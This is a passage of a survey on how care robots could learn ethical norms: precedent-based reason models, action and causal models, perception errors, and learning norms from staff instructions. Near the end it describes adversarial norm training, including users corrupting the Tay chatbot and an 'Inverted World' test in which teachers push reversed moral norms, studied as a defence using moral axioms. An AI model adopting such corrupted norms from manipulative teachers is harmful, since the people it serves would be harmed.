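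McLaren deliberately left this decision to people because he considered reaching the ethical conclusion a human obligation. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* also notes that there is no universal agreement on which ethical theory is best, so a program that gave verdicts would have to favor one theory. Neither program could have given verdicts anyway, because it could find reasons for and against an action but had no ranking of them.

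### The reason model

In research on AI and law, the philosopher John Horty developed a model of precedent, called the reason model, that derives a ranking of reasons from past decisions. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) gives a compact account of it.

A factor is a relevant fact that favours one of two outcomes, and a situation is a set of factors. A reason for an outcome is a set of one or more factors that all favour it. A case consists of a situation, an outcome, and the reason for that outcome, whose factors must all be in the situation.

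Suppose someone chose an outcome in situation *X* because of reason *U*. According to the model, *U* outranks every opposing reason that was present in *X*. So does any reason that contains all of *U*, since further support for an outcome cannot weaken the case for it. In symbols, where *V* is a reason for the winning outcome, *W* is a reason for the losing one, and ⊆ means "is contained in":

`W < V if W ⊆ X and U ⊆ V`

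A collection of cases, or case base, is inconsistent if it ranks some reason *V* above *W* and also *W* above *V*. A new decision must keep a consistent case base consistent. Precedents force an outcome when deciding the opposite way, for any available reason, would make the case base inconsistent.

In the care robot example, a resident refuses a tablet. Missing it is likely to harm her (*h*), which favours alerting the nurse, but she is competent according to her records (*p*), which favours leaving her alone. The nurse on duty decides that the robot should send the alert, and gives *h* as the reason. From this single case, the robot derives that *h* outranks *p*. The table shows what follows for two later refusals.

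| Later refusal | Factors for an alert | Factors for leaving her alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident also seems confused today (*d*) | *h*, *d* | *p* | Alert |
| She would lose little benefit without the tablet (*b*) | *h* | *p*, *b* | Open |

In the first of these refusals, the only possible reason for leaving her alone is *p*. Relying on it would rank *p* above *h*, which contradicts the precedent. The robot can send the alert without asking anyone.

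The other refusal might involve an old sleeping tablet that hardly works any more but is risky to stop suddenly. The precedent does not settle this case, because *b* was absent from it. If the nurse wants an alert because of *h*, the robot learns that *h* outranks *p* and *b* combined. If she prefers to leave the resident alone because of *p* and *b*, it learns that those two combined outrank *h*. However, she cannot give *p* alone as her reason, because the precedent established that *p* alone does not outrank *h*.

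A consistent case base never forces both outcomes in the same case, whereas GenEth's driving principle often preferred each of two actions to the other. In the reason model, only a past decision or the lack of any opposing reason can force an outcome, so the robot can recognise a case where neither outcome is forced and abstain by passing it to a person.

### What the stated reason adds

Many collections of judged cases contain verdicts without reasons. A program can still use them if it treats all the factors favoring the winning side as the reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes this variant, which Horty calls the result model.

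The variant yields less knowledge. Suppose the robot's first case had included the resident's confusion, so that *h* and *d* favoured the alert and *p* opposed it. If the nurse named *h* as her reason, the robot could also handle a resident who is at risk but not confused. If she gave no reason, it would learn only that *h* and *d* together outrank *p*, and it would have to ask again about such a resident.

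The gain depends on the reason being accurate. If a nurse names the risk out of habit when she was really worried about the confusion, the robot learns a stronger rule than she holds and would override competent residents in cases where she would not. A cautious designer might treat all the winning factors together as the reason until a nurse confirms that fewer would have been enough.

### Building up norms one decision at a time

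In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, Canavotto and Horty (2022) proposed using the reason model to get norms into machines. In their hybrid approach, people make decisions and explain them, and the model determines what these decisions imply for other cases.

In the abstract of a later talk, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) points out that a body of norms can grow piecemeal in this way, and that the work can be distributed. Common-law courts have long worked like this. Each person decides only the case in front of them, so nobody has to foresee every exception. Nor does anyone have to know the whole system, because the requirement of consistency coordinates people who may never meet.

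Their example application is a robot childminder, which Canavotto also presented at a seminar as joint work with Horty and Eric Pacuit (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023, *Normative Reasoning for AI*). Suppose a hungry child asks the robot for a biscuit, and her father tells it to refuse because dinner is soon. The next day, she is hungry and asks again before dinner, but it is her birthday. Her grandmother may allow the biscuit because the child is hungry and it is her birthday, but not because of hunger alone. If the grandmother allows it, the robot learns an exception that the father never mentioned.

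This approach suits a family because parents have the authority to make most of the rules at home. If they are consistent about biscuits, a robot that follows their decisions has little more to get right. Nurses do not have the same authority over a competent adult's refusal of treatment, so a care robot could follow its precedents perfectly and still wrong a resident.

The number of decisions such a robot needs depends on the number of factors and on which cases come up. With three factors on each side, there are 49 possible situations with at least one factor for each outcome. The nurse's decision that *h* outranks *p* settles four of them. If she had chosen an alert because of *h* despite all three opposing factors, her decision would have settled 28. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million such situations, and the same decision about *h* and *p* settles about one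 in 2,000. Many of these combinations would never occur in a care home, but the robot would probably have to ask often at first. Its designers could reduce the number of questions by asking the staff about a few hard cases early, particularly ones where a strong reason conflicts with many weaker ones.

Horty is also involved in a project called AXAIS with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. According to WWTF, a Viennese research fund, the project aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions and combines this with automatic translation of written codes.

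### Who chooses the factors

The reason model can learn how factors rank, but someone must first decide what the factors are. A paper by Canavotto in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows how much this choice matters. On Monday, a teacher sets homework that is due on Friday. Ann writes straight away that she will be at a conference all week, and gets an extension. On Wednesday, Bob writes that he will be at a conference on Thursday and Friday, and the teacher refuses him an extension. Bob complains that Ann was in a similar situation.

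If attending a conference is the only factor that differs between students, Bob is right. But if asking late is also a factor, the teacher can treat the two requests differently without contradicting herself. The model does not determine which description is correct. This is a serious weakness if people can add factors whenever they like, because they can find a difference between any two cases and no precedent constrains them. If nobody can add factors, the robot cannot learn an exception that its designers overlooked. A care home might let nurses propose new factors but have someone else approve them.

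Factors also have only two values, so a case can record whether a resident is at risk of harm but not how great the harm is, which GenEth's ethicists could specify. Canavotto gives the example of a student asking for an extension, where the number of earlier requests matters because each one weakens the case for granting another. Several researchers have extended the reason model to factors with more than two values.

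Each factor must also always favour the same outcome, which can be hard to arrange. For example, if a resident has refused the same tablet for three days, this may show that her decision is settled, which favours leaving her alone. It may also mean that the harm is building up, which favours an alert. The designers would have to notice this problem and replace the number of refusals with two separate factors.

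Some factors, such as whether a resident is competent, must be inferred from more basic facts, such as whether she knows what the tablet is for, and people may disagree about what those facts show. In 2023 Canavotto and Horty published two papers on arranging factors in hierarchies. With such a hierarchy, a nurse could give a reason for classifying a resident as competent, and this decision could constrain later classifications just as her decision about an alert constrains later decisions about alerts. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) builds on a hierarchical version of the reason model to infer decisions in new cases. This approach leaves designers fewer intermediate definitions to write, but they must still provide the basic facts at the bottom of the hierarchy.

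### When precedents conflict

So far, the robot's case base has been consistent, but real ones often are not. Canavotto notes that researchers have begun treating the training data of machine learning systems as precedents, either to build interpretable systems or to explain the output of existing ones, and that such data is typically inconsistent. The original rule is useless here because it requires every new decision to leave the case base consistent, which no decision can do if the case base is already inconsistent.

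Horty suggested a more general rule, which Canavotto worked out in detail: a new decision must not introduce any inconsistency that was not there before. To apply it, one looks for two kinds of precedent:

- A precedent **conflicts** with a proposed decision if it had the opposite outcome, its reason is present in the new situation, and the reason for the proposed decision was present in the old one.
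- A precedent **supports** a proposed decision if it had the same outcome, the proposed reason contains the precedent's reason, and every opposing factor in the new situation was also present in the old one.

The rule prohibits a decision if at least one precedent conflicts with it and none supports it. Canavotto proved that the rule always leaves at least one permitted decision, so contradictory precedents never produce contradictory obligations.

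Suppose a second nurse deals with the sleeping tablet. She leaves the resident alone, but gives *p* as her only reason. This breaks the rule, because the first nurse ranked *h* above *p*. The decision itself was permissible, and she could have avoided the conflict by mentioning *b*. A program that checked her entry at once could ask whether *b* had mattered to her. If the entry stands, the two precedents have the following effects:

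| Factors present | Supports an alert | Supports leaving her alone | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*, *p* | First nurse's decision | Second nurse's decision | Either |
| *h*, *d*, *p* | First nurse's decision | None | Alert |
| *h*, *p*, *b* | None | Second nurse's decision | Leave her alone |
| *d*, *p* | None | None | Either |

Despite the conflict, the robot can still decide what to do in the second and third rows, because only one of the precedents applies to each of those situations. A precedent can also fail to apply because the new case lacks the reason it was based on. In one of Canavotto's examples, Mrs B and Mr C have each spent only a month in a new country and want to be taxed there. An earlier ruling held that a month was too short, but Mrs B won her case because she had a permanent job there. Mr C has no such job, so he cannot rely on her case, and the earlier ruling applies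 to him.

The first and last rows of the table have the same result for different reasons. In the first row, two nurses made relevant decisions but disagreed, while in the last, nobody has made a relevant decision. As Canavotto acknowledges, the model basically ignores conflicting requirements and permits both decisions. That may suit a judge, who can then use her own judgment. A robot with no judgment of its own should abstain in both cases, but it would help if it reported which one it had encountered, because one more decision may settle the last row, while the nurses need to discuss their disagreement in the first.

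When permitted decisions each contradict some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring one decision to another if fewer precedents conflict with it and at least as many support it. This does not help in the first row, where one precedent supports each decision and one conflicts with it. Nor would it help if nine more nurses agreed with the first, because a case in the model does not record who made the decision and a case base is a set, so ten identical decisions count as one. To count nurses, a designer would have to add their names to the cases, which would let the majority decide.

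Canavotto showed that a proposed decision can be checked for new inconsistencies by comparing it only with the precedents. With 100 precedents for each outcome, this takes at most 300 comparisons, whereas checking every pair of opposing reasons would involve over a million pairs if there are ten factors on each side. She returned to the subject in a 2025 journal article, *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents*.

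### Overruling a bad decision

A consistent case base can still be wrong. If the first nurse had left the resident alone because of *p*, the robot would have learned that competence outranks likely harm. That decision would also have settled the refusal of the sleeping tablet, because *p* and *b* together would outrank *h* as well. Two care homes with equally good nurses could end up with opposite rules because of who was on duty at the first refusal.

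Later nurses can limit a bad precedent by pointing to a new factor, but they cannot reverse it. The rule forbids a nurse from contradicting the precedent in the same situation, even if she thinks it is mistaken. If she contradicts it anyway, the robot treats both decisions as permissible, as in the first row of the table.

Courts deal with this by overruling earlier decisions. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the order of decisions in time to a formal model of precedent. The model can then represent two kinds of cases that don't bind later courts: overruled cases and cases decided *per incuriam*, in which the court overlooked a binding authority. The paper also identifies conditions under which rank and time are enough to produce a single answer when binding precedents conflict. A care home could adopt a similar system, in which an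 ethics committee can overrule a head nurse, who can overrule the nurse on duty. The home would have to decide who ranks above whom, which is a normative decision that the robot cannot learn from the cases. The committee's decisions would also prevail because of its rank, even though they can be wrong.

Removing the bad case may not be enough. Suppose the robot stores its own decisions as precedents. After the first nurse's decision, it alerts staff about fifty other residents because of *h*, which creates fifty more cases that rank *h* above *p*. If the committee then overrules the nurse, her ranking still stands because of those cases. The designers can prevent this by storing only decisions made by people. They lose nothing, because Canavotto's analysis implies that a decision already supported by a precedent adds nothing to the ranking. Decisions by nurses who were following the precedent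 are harder to deal with, since they look like independent judgments. The robot would need to record which precedents were in force when each nurse decided, so that the committee could review those decisions as well.

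## Learning what actions do and recognising what matters in a situation

A ranking of reasons only helps a robot that can tell which reasons are present. When the nurse ranked likely harm above competence, somebody had already established that missing the tablet was likely to harm the resident. If facts like this are wrong, a correct principle can give a wrong verdict. Suppose the robot's drug data wrongly list the old sleeping tablet as safe to stop abruptly. When a competent resident refuses it, the robot finds no reason to alert anyone and leaves her alone, as would be right if the refusal were harmless.

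Such errors are hard to trace because the robot can cite a sound rule for what it did. They can also lead to the rule being damaged. An ethicist who saw only the bad outcome might enter the case in a program like GenEth with the verdict "alert the nurse" but keep the robot's own scores, which wrongly rate the refusal as harmless. The program would then look for a principle that requires an alert for a harmless refusal. The ethicist should have corrected the harm score instead.

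### Learning an action model

An action model lists the preconditions and effects of each action. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks. The robot can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the robot's hand is empty. The effects are the facts that the action makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects).

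To avoid writing such models by hand, researchers have developed programs that learn them from records. Each record contains the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. Suppose the care robot has two records of successfully handing over a glass of water:

| Record | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot holds glass, resident awake, television on | Resident holds glass, resident awake, television on |
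| 2 | Robot holds glass, resident awake, daughter visiting | Resident holds glass, resident awake, daughter visiting |

A precondition must have been true both times. This eliminates the television and the daughter, and leaves two candidates: the robot holds the glass, and the resident is awake. The effects are that the resident now holds the glass and the robot no longer does. If both handovers took place in daylight and the robot records this, daylight would be a third candidate. A cautious program keeps every candidate it cannot rule out, so the robot may refuse to hand over water at night, but it will not rely on a handover that is likely to fail.

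Elimination works badly when the records contain mistakes. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) notes that in some existing methods, a single inconsistent record may eliminate the correct hypothesis. If a sensor once wrongly registered the resident as asleep during a successful handover, the program would drop "resident awake" from the preconditions, and the robot might later let go of a glass while the resident was asleep.

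Many effects are also uncertain. A reminder sometimes leads a resident to take her medicine and sometimes does not, so the program has to estimate a probability. The simplest way is to count:

`P(next state | state, action) = times this next state followed / times the action was taken in this state`

If residents took their medicine after 70 of 100 reminders in similar circumstances, the estimated chance that a resident will take it after a reminder in those circumstances is 70%. The circumstances matter because a reminder may have a different effect on someone who is confused. Researchers call an effect that depends on circumstances a conditional effect.

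The results also depend on which actions someone has tried. In *Software World Models* (2026), a program learned to predict what a software change would break. With 100 records chosen for their usefulness to later decisions, it scored 0.529 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 100 random records it scored 0.399. A coding program can break a test copy of the software to see what happens, but a care robot can't withhold an alert to find out how ill a resident becomes, so it will have the fewest records of situations where mistakes are most serious.

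### Predicting consequences with a hand-written model

A designer who already understands how a situation works can write a simulation of it instead of having the system learn from records. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) did this in *Towards an Ethical Robot* with what they call a consequence engine. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each possible action and predicts what will happen to the robot and anyone nearby.

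In their example, a person is walking towards a hole. The engine rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

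The robot then uses a short ethical rule to select its action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. The proof mentioned earlier, from Dennis and colleagues' *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), concerns a robot of this design.

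Winfield and his co-authors tested the idea with small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the person. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the engine restarted every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in each cycle, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. The robot intercepted the "person" in every run of this trial.

When the researchers added a second "person" in equal danger, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%. It often went back and forth and reached neither. The engine had detected both dangers, so its predictions did not cause these failures. The robot had no rule for whom to save first, and small random differences between runs decided the outcome.

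The researchers programmed the model of the world by hand, and they acknowledge that the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. Winfield (2018) reports in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the engine assumes other people will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. In a related experiment, two robots with such engines approached each other in a corridor. In one of five runs, each wrongly predicted that the other would go straight, and they turned into each other's path. They dodged back and forth, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past.

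A later version could revise one assumption, that the other robot was irresponsible. The robot called out "danger!", and if the other robot replied that it had understood, the first robot dropped the assumption and did not intervene. The designers had written both models of the other robot in advance, so the reply only determined which one to use.

A hand-written simulation suits holes and collisions because the physics is well known and designers don't need records of real accidents. No comparable theory predicts whether Mrs Smith will take her tablet after a second reminder, so designers need either records or someone who knows her. They can also combine simulation with data. The 2014 paper mentions that feedback from real actions might be used to calibrate a robot's internal model.

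### When reminders appear to do harm

Records show what happened after an action, which may differ from what the action caused. In an invented example, a care home has data on 200 residents, half of whom received reminders from a robot to take their medicine. The table shows how many took it.

| Residents | Reminded | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 48 of 80 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Reliable | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
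| All | 67 of 100 (67%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Residents who got a reminder were more likely to take their medicine, by 30 percentage points among the forgetful and 5 among the reliable. But a program that compares only the totals will learn that a reminder lowers the chance of taking the medicine by 11 points, because staff set up most of the reminders for forgetful residents, who are more likely to miss a dose anyway. Forgetfulness is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets a reminder and who takes the medicine. A robot that relied on the totals would stop reminding people, even though its duty to prevent harm is sound.

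More records of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer. The records could cover every resident in the home and still mislead, so this is a different problem from an unrepresentative sample of opinion.

One remedy is adjustment. The program estimates the effect within each group, then averages the groups according to their share of all residents. Half of the 200 residents are forgetful, so the estimates are:

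`All reminded: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%`

`None reminded: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%`

Reminders now appear to raise the rate by 17.5 points. An action model with conditional effects would avoid the mistake similarly, by learning a separate probability for each group. Both methods need records of who is forgetful, and both still fail if another unrecorded difference affects who gets reminders.

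An experiment does not need that information. If a coin toss decides who gets a reminder, forgetful residents will be split about evenly between the two groups, and the totals can be compared directly. But a care home should not assign insulin reminders at random. It could test reminders for vitamin pills instead, or compare two types of reminder that staff consider equally safe, though the results might not carry over to insulin.

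The third remedy is to ask an expert how the data came about. A nurse may not know how much reminders help, but she can say that staff set them up for people who forget. The designers then know what to adjust for, which they could not learn from the numbers alone. Suppose the same table instead divided residents into "annoyed" and "calm", that reminders had been given out at random, and that the reminders caused the annoyance. The totals would then correctly show that reminders do harm, and adjusting for annoyance would hide that harm, because annoyance is one of the reminders' effects.

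The same data can support opposite conclusions about what a robot should do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes earlier work on a similar problem, in which several models of how actions change the world may fit the data but imply different probabilities of harm. A careful robot could keep every model its designers consider plausible and ask a person when the models lead to different verdicts.

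### Turning sensor data into ethically relevant features

Even with an accurate action model, a robot must judge the present situation correctly. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows how a robot can produce the scores that a principle like GenEth's needs. The robot turns sensor readings into perceptions, uses these to fill in a matrix with the scores of each possible action, and then applies the learned principle to pick the preferable action. The paper's eldercare robot uses inputs that include battery level, motion, speech, images and information from a human overseer, and it gives each action seven scores. If each score were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all seven would be right only about 70% of the time, although many errors would not change the choice of action.

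Some features are simple to measure. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a robot that monitors conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser and senses how loudly the patient is speaking. Risk to a person is much harder to measure. They point out that perceiving it accurately is difficult even in controlled settings and depends on context, such as whether the person is frail or a nurse is present.

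For features like these, designers usually train a classifier. People first label many examples, such as images of residents marked "dressed" or "undressed". A neural network then learns to predict the labels. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) explains that the network gives each possible label a probability, and that the system typically adopts the most probable one. The system can also calculate how uncertain each prediction is and ignore predictions that are likely to be wrong.

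Labelling the data may require ethical judgment. Nurses who label residents as "highly distressed" must decide how much distress counts as high, and the network learns their threshold. That threshold later determines what the robot does, even though the system treats it as a fact.

A symbolic reasoner (a program that derives conclusions from explicit rules and facts) may need a yes or no, or a degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) extends rules for a healthcare robot with fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. The degree to which a condition is true is different from a classifier's probability that it is true. A 60% probability of severe confusion means that the resident may well be severely confused or not confused at all. Moderate confusion is a different condition and may call for a different response.

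A yes-or-no variable can also combine situations that should be separate. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives sample rules for a home-care robot. If the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time. The exception also covers someone who is unconscious or whose faint "yes" the speech recogniser missed. The researchers report that a logic checker flagged the rule as too restrictive for the robot's purpose. A variable with separate values for "refused" and "no answer" would allow a better rule.

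### Following one error to the verdict

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, work with a nursing-home rule that is simple enough to follow all the way through. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should do so unless she is undressed. In that case, it should leave them closed and explain why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. As logic, the rule has three parts:

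- asked and dressed → open
- asked, undressed and not highly distressed → keep closed and explain
- asked, undressed and highly distressed → open

Suppose a calm resident in her underwear asks for the curtains to be opened. She has a blanket around her shoulders, and the classifier gives a 55% probability that she is dressed. The system adopts the more probable label and sets "dressed" to true. The reasoner correctly applies the first part of the rule to this input and derives an obligation to open the curtains. The robot opens them, and people outside can see her.

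If she had been highly distressed, the same error would have made no difference, because the robot should have opened the curtains anyway. A classifier's overall accuracy therefore does not reliably show how often the robot will do the wrong thing. Designers need to test how often its errors change the verdict, and how bad the results are when they do.

They should also reconsider treating a 55% probability that the resident is dressed as "true". Suppose exposing an undressed resident is ten times as bad as leaving the curtains closed for a dressed one. If *p* is the probability that she is dressed, opening the curtains has the lower expected harm only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, so *p* must be above about 91%. The number ten is a normative judgment, and a system that adopts the most probable label in effect sets that number without consulting anyone. At 55%, the robot would do better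 to ask her whether she is dressed.

### Recent systems

Even in 2025 and 2026, few ethical decision systems appear to learn their own causal or action models. Except where language models supply the facts, researchers still tend to specify the effects of actions by hand and concentrate on how to evaluate those effects.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that considers sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes and can apply several moral theories at once. For each possible outcome of a plan, it checks whether another plan would foreseeably have been preferable, which counts as an objection. It then chooses the plan with the lowest probability of objections, counting an outcome more than once if several apply.

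Their main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. With a value of −10 for each death, stealing has an expected value of −5. If he waits, Hal has only a 16% chance of surviving both hours, so waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and a utilitarian would tell him to steal.

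The researchers set these probabilities themselves, which is reasonable for a test of the planner. But if Hal's risk were 25% an hour, he would have about a 56% chance of surviving both hours, and waiting would score about −4.4, so under the same moral theory he should wait. The planner took 52 to 77 milliseconds to reach a decision in a larger version of the example, but finding out Hal's real risk would take much longer.

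Some systems learn to recognise harm. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) studies programs that play text-based games in which they can behave unethically. During training, one earlier program used predictions of harm to lower the value it assigned to harmful actions. The paper's method steers a program after training, with separate control over different ethical attributes, and reduces the number of violations. This is closer to feature recognition than to a causal model, since it identifies objectionable actions without predicting their consequences.

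Work outside ethics gives some idea of what learned models can now do. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a game-playing program predicted the result of each available action and chose the action with the best predicted result. It scored 66.4%, compared with 70.4% when it could see the true results. To train the predictor for this test, the researchers also recorded the results of actions the program would not have chosen. Trying out such actions is easy in a game but often unacceptable in a care home.

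The predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the program had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. A care robot with a similar model might predict almost perfectly what happens when it brings a resident her usual tablets, but predict poorly what is in her bedside drawer.

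## Learning norms from instruction and from observed behaviour

A care home also has norms too minor for anyone to ask an ethicist about or record as a precedent. For example, staff knock before entering a bedroom and don't vacuum beside a resident who has dozed off. New employees learn these norms from their colleagues' instructions and behaviour, and researchers have built systems that learn from each source.

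Instruction and observed behaviour can teach different norms. A descriptive norm is what people usually do, and an injunctive norm is what people think one should do. Suppose most of the staff discuss residents in the lift, where visitors can hear, although nearly all the staff think this is wrong. A robot that watched the staff would learn the descriptive norm, while a robot that asked them would learn the injunctive one.

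### Turning a sentence into a norm frame

At Northwestern University, Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus built a system that learns injunctive norms from English sentences. It stores each one in a norm frame, a structure they introduced in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022). From "You should not eat in the library", the system produces this frame:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | The agent is in a library |
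| Behaviour | The agent is eating |
| Evaluation | Impermissible |

The evaluation can also be "obligatory" or "optional", and some sentences leave it partly open. For example, "You don't have to wear shoes" means wearing shoes is either optional or impermissible. An early version of the frame had a fourth slot for how common the behaviour is, which would hold a descriptive norm.

Olson's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, describes how the system fills the slots. A language parser first generates the possible logical readings of a sentence. About fifty hand-written rules then search these readings for an evaluation, a behaviour and a context. Some words are still ambiguous after this. "Eat", for example, matches two concepts in the system's knowledge base, one for eating and one for having a meal, so Olson scored the concepts by hand to determine which one the system selects.

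Olson tested the system on 50 instructions, mostly from etiquette books and websites, and 55 similar sentences that state no norm, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised 48 of the instructions, producing a correct frame for each, and ignored 53 of the other sentences. But Olson calls these sentences a training dataset and reports no separate test set. The result shows that the rules suit short, simple sentences like these, but nurses giving instructions during a shift are unlikely to speak this way.

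The parser also ignores who a norm applies to. It would turn "Karli should not eat in the library" into a norm for everyone. In a care home, "Mrs Smith should not have grapefruit" would become a ban on grapefruit for all residents.

Exceptions are easy to get wrong too. In one of Olson's examples, Karli forbids the system to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, then adds that she doesn't mind it doing so if her son is asleep. Olson puts the sleeping son in the context slot of the existing frame. But that frame still has the evaluation "impermissible", so it now marks the cooking as impermissible exactly when Karli allows it. The exception needs its own frame and a way to decide which frame applies.

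### When one teacher's instructions conflict

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) provides a method for resolving conflicts between instructions from a single person. The method depends on which other behaviours each instruction covers. A prohibition covers every more specific version of the behaviour, so "Do not cook" also rules out cooking vegetables. An obligation covers more general versions instead, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection, but someone who must cook need not cook vegetables, because any other dish would do.

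Later instructions can cancel some of these inferences. Suppose a resident tells the care robot, "Don't come into my room", and the next day says, "You may come in to bring my tablets." The robot infers that it may enter with the tablets and must otherwise stay out. If she gives these instructions in the opposite order, the general prohibition cancels the earlier permission, so the robot must stay out even when it has her tablets. A system that always preferred the more specific instruction would still enter with them.

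Either response could be a mistake. The resident may want no more visits from the robot, or she may have been annoyed about something else and forgotten the tablets. The robot can't tell which from the order of her sentences, and since a missed dose could harm her, it should ask.

Someone must also choose a default norm for robot actions that no instruction covers. Olson's planning system can treat these actions as either forbidden or permitted. As a default, he recommends forbidding sensitive actions, such as sharing personal information, and permitting simple ones, such as sitting on a couch.

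### Combining several teachers

When several people give instructions, the system treats each instruction as uncertain evidence of what the group believes. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows some support to remain undecided. If a nurse says that vacuuming after lunch is forbidden, and the system rates her statement 0.6 reliable, it assigns 0.6 to "forbidden" and leaves 0.4 undecided. With ordinary probability theory, the system would have to divide that 0.4 among the other possible answers, although her statement provides no evidence for any of them.

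Dempster's rule combines two such assignments, *m*₁ and *m*₂. For each answer *C*, it multiplies the support for every pair of answers *A* and *B* whose overlap is *C*, and adds up the products:

`m(C) = sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B), divided by (1 − K)`

*K* is the total for pairs that contradict each other. Suppose a second nurse says that vacuuming after lunch is permitted, with a reliability of 0.5. The products are:

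| | Second nurse: permitted (0.5) | Second nurse: undecided (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **First nurse: forbidden (0.6)** | Contradiction, 0.30 | Forbidden, 0.30 |
| **First nurse: undecided (0.4)** | Permitted, 0.20 | Undecided, 0.20 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other products by 0.7. This leaves about 0.43 for "forbidden", 0.29 for "permitted" and 0.29 undecided.

To reach a verdict, the system averages an answer's lowest and highest possible support. For "forbidden", the lowest is 0.43 and the highest, which includes the undecided part, is 0.71, so the average is 0.57. The system accepts a norm only if this average is at least 0.9, so it accepts neither answer. If the second nurse had also said "forbidden", even with a reliability of 0.5, the average would have been exactly 0.9 and the system would have accepted the prohibition.

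The rule discards the 0.30, so the final numbers do not show that the nurses contradicted each other. A designer could have the robot also report *K* so that staff know when they have a disagreement to settle.

The result also depends heavily on the reliability assigned to each speaker. Olson suggests that listeners estimate how truthful a speaker is by asking how truthful they would be in the same position. In his example, Demarcus, who works in a coffee shop, shouts at a customer to put on shoes. Because his boss is pressuring him, his statement gets a reliability of only 0.3 as evidence of what he believes. Karli, who speaks freely in a library, gets 0.9. Olson acknowledges that this method is a problem for a machine, because it has no experience of being afraid of a boss.

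The thesis makes two changes to Dempster's rule. The system always leaves a little support undecided, so that one completely certain teacher cannot cancel out everyone who disagrees. It also avoids counting the same evidence twice. But a teacher who repeats an instruction on another occasion still counts twice, and Olson suggests that the system may need to use only each person's latest statement. Repeated statements matter because a small majority can be decisive. If every statement has a reliability of 0.9, by our calculation two teachers who say "forbidden" and one who says "permitted" produce an average of 0.91 for "forbidden", which is enough for the system to accept it.

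### Teaching a machine bad norms

A system that adopts whatever most of its teachers say is easy to corrupt. Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day because it had picked up racist and misogynistic language from users. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) tested whether a few fixed moral principles could protect their system from being corrupted in this way.

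The test is based on a questionnaire from research on moral development. In such studies, people judge whether an action would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. They tend to accept breaches of convention, such as a boy entering the girls' bathroom, but not moral wrongs, such as a child hitting his brother.

Olson and Forbus collected 109 actions from these studies, 34 moral and 75 conventional. They then taught the system the norms of an "Inverted World", in which every evaluation was reversed, so that people should hit one another and eat with their fingers. Ideally, the system would reject the reversed moral norms but learn the reversed conventions.

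One version of the system had five axioms, which forbade harming an agent, hindering freedom, acting unfairly and blocking access to resources, and required helping others. Before accepting what teachers said about an action, this version tried to derive a verdict from the axioms and its background knowledge. For example, it could derive that kicking a dog is impermissible because a dog is an agent, kicking an agent harms it, and harming an agent is impermissible. It would then ignore teachers who recommended kicking dogs, however many there were.

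| Result in the Inverted World | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases involving a prohibition, judged correctly | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
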